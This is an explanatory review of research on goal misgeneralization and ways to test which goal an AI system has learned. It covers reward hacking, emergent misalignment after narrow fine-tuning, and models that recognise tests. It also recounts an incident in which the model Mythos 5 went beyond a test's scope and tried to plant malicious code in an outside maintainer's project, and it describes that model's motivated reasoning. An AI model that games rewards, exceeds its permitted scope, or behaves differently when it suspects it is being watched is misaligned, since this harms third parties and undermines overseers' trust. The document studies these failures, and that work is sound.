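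During testing, the researchers paired the agent with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent failed at its task in both tests, but in the first it still followed its partner well.

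A goal test therefore has to measure return on both the intended goal and the proxy goal. If an agent gets low return on the intended goal but high return on the proxy, this indicates that it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Low return on both indicates incompetence. Shape bias needs a second measure for the same reason.

The published definitions differ in how much they require. Langosco and colleagues say a policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new setting and the pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a rule with no goal does. They tested this definition on a small grid, using paths they generated themselves instead of paths from trained agents. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. This method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A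 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition does not formally state what counts as low reward.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little further training would let it do the task well. This is harder to establish, but it excludes agents that could not have done the task anyway.

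### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea of separating two goals. A *level* is one generated situation, such as a maze with walls, a mouse and some cheese in particular positions. Let *V*(*π*, *θ*) be policy *π*'s expected return in level *θ* under the intended goal, and *Ṽ*(*π*, *θ*) its expected return under the proxy goal.

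- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximises *Ṽ*(*π*, *θ*) also maximises *V*(*π*, *θ*). Training in such a level never discourages perfect pursuit of the proxy goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximises *Ṽ*(*π*, *θ*) has *V*(*π*, *θ*) < max *V*(·, *θ*) − *C*. Perfect pursuit of the proxy goal can then cost more than *C* in intended return.

Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. But if walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because no policy can reach it. If walls seal off only the corner, all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. That maze counts as distinguishing,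 even though some of those policies would reach the cheese.

### When cheese away from the corner is rare

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise average return over a fixed mixture of levels. A share *α* of the training levels are *C*-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, in deployment, the distinguishing share rises to *β*. Returns are normalized to run from 0 to 1. Since training rarely finds the very best policy, the theorem allows it to stop at any policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. If *α* ≤ *ε*, then some policy *π* is perfect at the proxy goal in deployment and also satisfies

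*V*(*π*, training) ≥ max *V*(·, training) − *ε*

*V*(*π*, deployment) < max *V*(·, deployment) − *βC*.

If levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can perform nearly optimally during training and then fail badly afterward.

To apply the proof to the maze, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. In the other 99%, the cheese is in the corner, so a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner loses no return. In the remaining 1%, it can lose at most the full return of 1. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

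Actual losses are slightly smaller because later rewards count for less. In the experiments below, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. If every path takes 20 steps, the best policy averages 0.981 in training and the corner-seeking policy averages 0.971. In deployment, where the cheese is never in the corner, the best policy still earns 0.981, but the corner-seeking policy earns nothing unless it happens to cross the cheese on its way.

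The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, not that training will find it. That depends on the network and the training method.

### Training against the worst levels

The second theorem replaces average return with *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

*G*(*π*, *θ*) = max *V*(·, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*).

Imagine an adversary that looks at the policy and picks the mixture of levels with the highest average regret. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest against this adversary. According to the theorem, every policy *π* within *ε* of that minimum satisfies

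*V*(*π*, deployment) ≥ max *V*(·, deployment) − *ε*

for any mixture of the available levels in deployment. The share *α* doesn't appear, so it does not matter how rare the distinguishing levels were at the start.

In this proof, the policy receives the full layout of each level, so one policy can be the best in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that minimum has an average regret of at most *ε* on the adversary's mixture, and therefore on every other mixture. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't qualify, because the adversary can choose mazes where the mouse misses cheese worth 0.98. If the agent receives only part of the layout, there may be no policy that does well in every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

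An adversary that minimised the agent's return would pick mazes in which walls seal off the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary on the corner task, for most training mixtures about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, and the agents failed even with the cheese in the corner. Maximising regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy can succeed.

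### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested practical versions of both kinds of training in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents with ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing.

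| Environment | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, but on distinguishing levels their proxy return rose as their intended return fell. For Keys and Chests, proxy return was measured by the average number of keys the agent carried. The agent can use at most three keys on chests in those levels, so carrying more than three suggests that it was collecting keys for their own sake.

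The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels. They repeatedly generate new levels, estimate the agent's regret in each, keep those with the highest regret and train on them. One method can only reuse levels that the generator has produced, while another also makes edited copies, for example by moving walls or the mouse. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from a rare existing one, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

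In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The editing method was strongest when a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

The best possible return in a level can rarely be calculated exactly outside small mazes. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests this estimate was too low, because an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when only three chests are present. Regret was therefore underestimated, and the store did not fill with the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

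Every regret-based method that used the practical estimate also failed when distinguishing levels made up too small a share of the training mixture. An adversary can't select levels that are never generated. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits create distinguishing levels, the editing method prevented misgeneralization even if the original mixture had none. In one maze layout with 122 possible positions for the cheese, several agents found it in most positions but missed it in a few.

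The regret-based runs took roughly twice as long as the ordinary ones, so extra compute may explain part of their advantage, but a longer experiment on Cheese on a Dish suggests that it is not the main reason. When the share of distinguishing levels was very low, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

However, the 1% threshold for that environment is weak evidence about mazes in general, because the researchers designed the agent's input to encourage the proxy goal. The input repeated the dish's position in six layers and gave the cheese's position in only one. When each position had one layer, all the methods were fairly robust even at low shares.

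### What the guarantee assumes

Regret-based training does not require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but it does require access during training to levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, for example from a simulator. The theorem covers new mixtures of the levels that the adversary can choose, so its guarantee does not extend to kinds of situations that the simulator cannot produce.

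The other requirement is a correct reward in those levels. This is easy with cheese, because the program can check whether the mouse has reached it. But a designer who writes a reward with ordinary cases in mind may get unusual ones wrong, and an adversary that searches for high regret would then train the agent heavily on those mistakes. *CoinRun* (2023) explores a way to relax this requirement. It reports that an agent generalized correctly when it kept learning on levels with the coin moved but received no reward information there, though it still needed access to the distinguishing levels.

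### Which goal wins when training leaves it open

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents form. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. At test, each maze held two objects. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

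The choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. A single score for each object, based on three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. After the second round, agents also continued to favor features of the first object, even if the second object did not share them. The most recent reward therefore does not fully predict what an agent will pursue.

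Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem followed colour. Both studies used convolutional networks, so neither preference is a general property of such networks. The particular objects probably matter, since Brown and Young found that crosses attracted agents most and black objects least. They trained each agent only once and used a single network design, so the details may not hold for other training runs or designs.

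### Integration in the service of the wrong goal

Tests for local shortcuts and tests of which goal an agent has learned both use cases where two rules that produced the same behavior in training produce different behavior. A task that requires global integration can block a local shortcut, because the shortcut uses less of the input than the intended solution does. This may not work against a proxy goal, which can depend on as much of the input as the intended goal.

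In Cheese on a Dish, both goals require the agent to locate an object and find a path to it through the walls. Whether a path works can depend on distant parts of the maze, but an agent could find paths perfectly and still go to the dish. When the proxy goal is to reach a fixed corner, the intended goal also requires the agent to know the cheese's position, which it can get from a single square. Both goals still require finding a route, which is the part of the task that needs integration. In the sphere world, the proxy goal even required the agent to track a moving partner past obstacles and remember the order of its visits.

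Some proxies are simpler than the intended goal. In CoinRun, "go right" does not require finding the coin, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn simple proxies more readily. But training on a few levels in which going right missed the coin corrected the CoinRun agent. Harder obstacles would have required more integration without giving the agent any reason to prefer the coin.

An agent that cannot relate the parts of a maze cannot pursue either goal well, so its failure doesn't show which one it learned. A test of integration can help show that an agent is capable of the intended task, as the definition by Shah and colleagues requires. Identifying the agent's goal then requires testing it in situations where the two goals lead to different behavior.

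A matched pair of mazes could test whether an agent has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. Both mazes would have the same walls and the same starting position for the mouse, but the cheese would be in the corner in one and elsewhere in the other. An agent would score only if it solved both mazes, so a corner-seeking agent would score zero because it would fail the second. An agent that could not find its way at all would also score zero, so the test would also have to record where each agent went.

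## Tests of goal generalization in language models and robots

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested robots in a way much like this pair of mazes. The robots used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right. In all 400 training demonstrations, the background was brown when the instruction was to use the left mat and white when it was to use the right, so a robot could do equally well by following the instruction or the background. The test included crossed trials, such as a brown background with an instruction to use the right mat.

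On crossed trials, the team measured success and a *shortcut rate*, the share of trials in which the robot attempted the task that the cue suggested. Each trial can count towards at most one of these. The team ran a similar test with a real robot and a cup. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green one right. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple.

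| Task and cue | Model | Success, familiar trials | Success, crossed trials | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated cube, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Real cup, colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
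| Real cup, colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the cube, π0 and SmolVLA both failed nearly every crossed trial, but for different reasons. π0 always did what the background suggested, so it was competently pursuing a proxy goal. SmolVLA never followed the background, and apparently failed because the combination of picture and instruction was new to it. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

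The towel changes much more of the picture than the cup does, and Gerigk and colleagues call it a global cue. Adding the towel made both models in the cup test follow the wrong rule more often, so the most harmful shortcut here used a global cue, not a local one.

Models trained on the same data could learn different rules. In another simulated task, the camera angle during training revealed the instruction. After training on the same demonstrations, π0 followed the angle in 99% of trials where the angle and instruction conflicted, while SmolVLA never did. General ability did not predict the result either. Among the vision-language models the team built into robots, the one with the best average benchmark score produced a robot with low success and a high shortcut rate.

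Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a classifier that predicts the robot's task from the image features. Training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task. On the cube task, π0's success on crossed trials rose from 0% to 62%, and its shortcut rate fell from 100% to 0%. Simple classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image, so the network kept the cue but stopped relying on it. The gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used crossed trials to choose the strength of the method for each model. The remedy therefore also needs access to distinguishing situations, like the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

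### When the right answer is always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the correct option in the required format. No training example contained an error, but a model could earn the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problems.

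The test used 135 new questions with the options in random order. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and answered 26% of the questions correctly. The same model trained with shuffled options answered 67% correctly. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general terms that training which fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one, and the larger models show that it does not always do so.

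Some models that chose A could still do the mathematics. In a question about juice prices, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose A. An AI judge found this mismatch between reasoning and answer on 66% of the model's test questions. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, found it on 19%. Even by the stricter check, some of the wrong choices were not arithmetic errors.

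The most useful part of the study is a small comparison between two versions of a prompt asking for help choosing between killing people for money and honest work as a career. After the mathematics training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but in none when the options were swapped. Before the training, the figures were 4% and 0%. The model had mostly learned to prefer the letter A, though someone who ran only the first version might have concluded that the training had given it violent preferences. The comparison used only one prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

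### Following instructions or sounding typical

A *reward model* scores another model's responses, and developers use those scores as the reward in training. People can check only some responses, so developers need to know what rule a reward model applies to the rest. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this with 69 pairs of datasets. For each pair, they trained a reward model on one dataset to pick the better of two responses, then tested it on the other dataset.

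The results looked good when the datasets differed only in subject. A version of LLaMA-30B trained on Python programming picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. To separate what a model can do from how its training generalized, Clymer and colleagues also divided such scores by the accuracy the same model reached after training on the target task itself. They call this ratio *elicitation*. Here it was 87%, which implies that the model reached about 97% when trained on the US history questions.

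Other datasets tested whether reward models prefer the response that follows the instruction, as intended, or the one that a typical internet writer would give. Ordinary training data fits both rules, because good answers usually also sound natural. One test prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters and mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the reply in capitals. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they tended to prefer the correct one.

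The trained LLaMA-30B's choices fit the rival rule, or something near it, better than they fit the correct answers. Over all the test datasets, it agreed with the correct answers 66% of the time, and 70% of the time with a cruder rule of picking whichever response the model had rated more probable before this training. Clymer and colleagues were less sure why. If reward models had learned "more probable is better" from the training examples, those trained on examples where that rule worked best should have followed it most closely afterwards, but this was only weakly true.

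Their benchmark, GENIES, consists of fifteen of the hardest pairs. Even the best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on six of them. Since the team selected pairs on which ordinary training did badly, these scores don't measure how often reward models go wrong in normal use. Larger models did better on new subjects but not, on average, on the probes. All the models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most about 30 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether that pattern still holds.

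### From one bad habit to many

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then also gave toxic or otherwise harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming.

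The insecure code fits at least two rules, a narrow one ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("act against the user's interests"). These rules imply different answers to questions about other subjects. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the broad effect appeared at a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The broad rule clearly had some influence, but most answers from GPT-4o and Llama were unaffected, so neither rule describes these models well by itself.

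The effect did not arise in a control experiment where the training data presented the insecure code as educational. If insecure code alone were responsible, the effect should still have appeared. The models seem to have learned something about the intention behind the code.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a possible reason why models learn the broad rule. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different narrow datasets changes a model's internal signals in nearly the same direction, and they later argued that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, in which the model loses a restraint rather than gaining a goal. Harmful answers to general questions are consistent with both accounts.

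*Reward hacking*, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, raises the same question. A model that earns reward by tricking an automatic test, for example, could have learned to exploit that kind of test, to look for easy reward everywhere, or to disregard what people want. Researchers disagree on which of these is typical. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found broader misalignment after training on constructed examples of reward hacking, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found it after training in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models.

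*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different outcome. Its model learned context-dependent tricks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. This result favours the middle rule, which is to take easy reward where it is available. The study used only reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained their model on artificial documents. The documents may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

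No test of this kind seems to have become standard. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposed a benchmark in November that divides emergent misalignment into components. Its references include an essay on the need for a better way to evaluate the effect and a position paper on the need for stronger evidence in the field.

### Replaying an attack with more facts

One of the more informative tests followed a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project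 whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. If it attacked because it was misinformed, correct information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the attack. Mythos 5 worked from summaries of its earlier steps, like the models that Belcak and colleagues tested. The investigators removed misleading words from one summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, while another program simulated every reply from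 the outside world. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements added. Only adding a section with an instruction not to attack greatly reduced the number of runs with an attack, to 3 of 25.

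These results weaken the explanation that the model lacked the relevant facts, since its summary included them. They also weaken the explanation that it could not understand those facts, since its answers to questions changed. The model also did not attack regardless of its instructions, because the explicit ban would then have had little effect.

Several explanations remain possible. Mythos 5 may give finishing the assigned task more weight than harm to outsiders, or it may reason about harm mainly when someone asks. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would fit that pattern.

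Alternatively, Mythos 5 may not have believed the added statements. In the replays, unlike in the original incident, the outside world was simulated, so disbelief would have been correct. Järviniemi and colleagues think this does not undermine their main findings. Mythos 5 often accepted the facts when questioned, which supports their view, but it could have answered one way and acted on a different assumption.

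### What a matched-pair test of goals would need

The replays changed the information in only one direction. They did not include a version in which the target really is part of the exercise and the rules permit an attack. A model that attacks in both versions, or in neither, is not responding to the difference between them.

In a less dangerous example of such a pair, a coding agent might have to fix a test failure. In one version, the user has noted that the program is right and the test is out of date. In the other, the user has noted that the test is right. The intended goal is to correct whichever is wrong, and the proxy goal is to make the test pass in the easiest way.

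| Agent | Test out of date | Test right | Passes the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects whichever is wrong | Changes the test | Repairs the program | Yes |
| Makes the test pass the easiest way | Changes the test | Changes the test | No |
| Never touches tests | Changes the program | Repairs the program | No |
| Cannot repair the program | Changes the test | Leaves the program broken | No |

The two versions of a test should differ in one fact, which must change the right action under the intended goal but not under the proxy goal. Everything else should stay the same, including the length of the notes and where the fact appears. The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues don't meet this standard because they added as many as 16 statements at once, so the totals don't show which statements mattered. A control version with an equally prominent but irrelevant change would show how much a model's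 behaviour shifts when nothing relevant has changed.

The intended solution and the shortcut should be about equally difficult. If repairing the program is much harder than editing the test, an agent that cannot repair the program looks much like one that could but edits the test instead. To distinguish them, the test maker can lock the test file and see whether the agent repairs the program. Clymer and colleagues' division by demonstrated capability serves a similar purpose. SmolVLA shows why this matters, since it failed nearly every crossed trial with the cube but never followed the background.

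Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the same problem in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in any run. The reasons for stopping in Opus 5.5's reasoning were mainly scope or harm, while those in GPT-5.5's were mainly practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attempt attacks if they were easier.

A joint score over the pair gives no credit for a fixed habit, whether reckless or cautious. On Mishra and colleagues' career question, the affected model chose honest work 16% of the time in one order and 100% in the other. If we treat the samples as independent, it would choose honest work in both orders only 16% of the time, compared with 96% before the training. The average of the two orders, 58%, would suggest a weak preference for honest work. As with the mazes, the test also has to record what the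 model did.

Fifty samples of one prompt measure how consistent a model is on that prompt, not whether it would make the same choice in another situation. Small differences in wording can matter a lot. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, likewise found that no model was uniformly stable when the same input appeared in different forms, and that switching datasets could reverse the ranking of models. A goal test would therefore need to use many pairs with different stories, tasks and wordings, and average the results over stories instead of repeated samples.

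### Models that recognize the test

A model that detects when its goals are being tested can pass every pair and still behave differently in real use. Joint scoring does not prevent this, because during the test the model could attack where the rules permit it and refrain where they do not.

The newer results of Järviniemi and colleagues are hard to interpret for this reason. In their 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers conclude that they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment.

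Recognizing a simulation can also distort results the other way. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody could be harmed. This doesn't fully excuse the attacks, which broke the task's rules even in a simulation. Models also wrongly conclude that they are in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. OpenAI has reported statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

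More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Later models may still notice clues that these models missed.

### Stated reasons and changing contexts

Asking a model for its reasons, or reading its reasoning, can misidentify its goal, though it seems quicker. On the juice question, the model's written reasoning pointed to option D, but the model chose A. Mishra and colleagues also cite Young (2026), a study of models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases, the model's private reasoning acknowledged the hint but its answer did not.

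Mythos 5's reasons were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued in most of its responses that someone who publicly mentions using AI coding tools must be part of the exercise, although many real programmers do the same. It sometimes treated a clock showing the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, although that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks.

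I find this plausible but not firmly established. Some of the one-sidedness may come from the fact that the maintainer *was* real, which made arguments for that conclusion less likely to look invalid. Limited ability is an unlikely explanation, since Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The investigators also point out that their evidence about causes is indirect, because they had no access to the training details.

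The remaining obstacle is that a model may have different goals in different contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests. The harmful behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Similarly, when Mishra and colleagues retrained their models with shuffled answer options, some recovered on mathematics but kept choosing A elsewhere. In two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B training runs, the retrained model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions about other subjects, such as biology and management.

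An average over all contexts would hide this. If a model passes 95% of pairs in general conversation and 20% in long coding tasks, it scores 87.5% on a test with nine conversation pairs for every coding pair. Scoring each context separately, including contexts that resemble the model's training, would reveal the weakness, but only in contexts the test maker thought to include.
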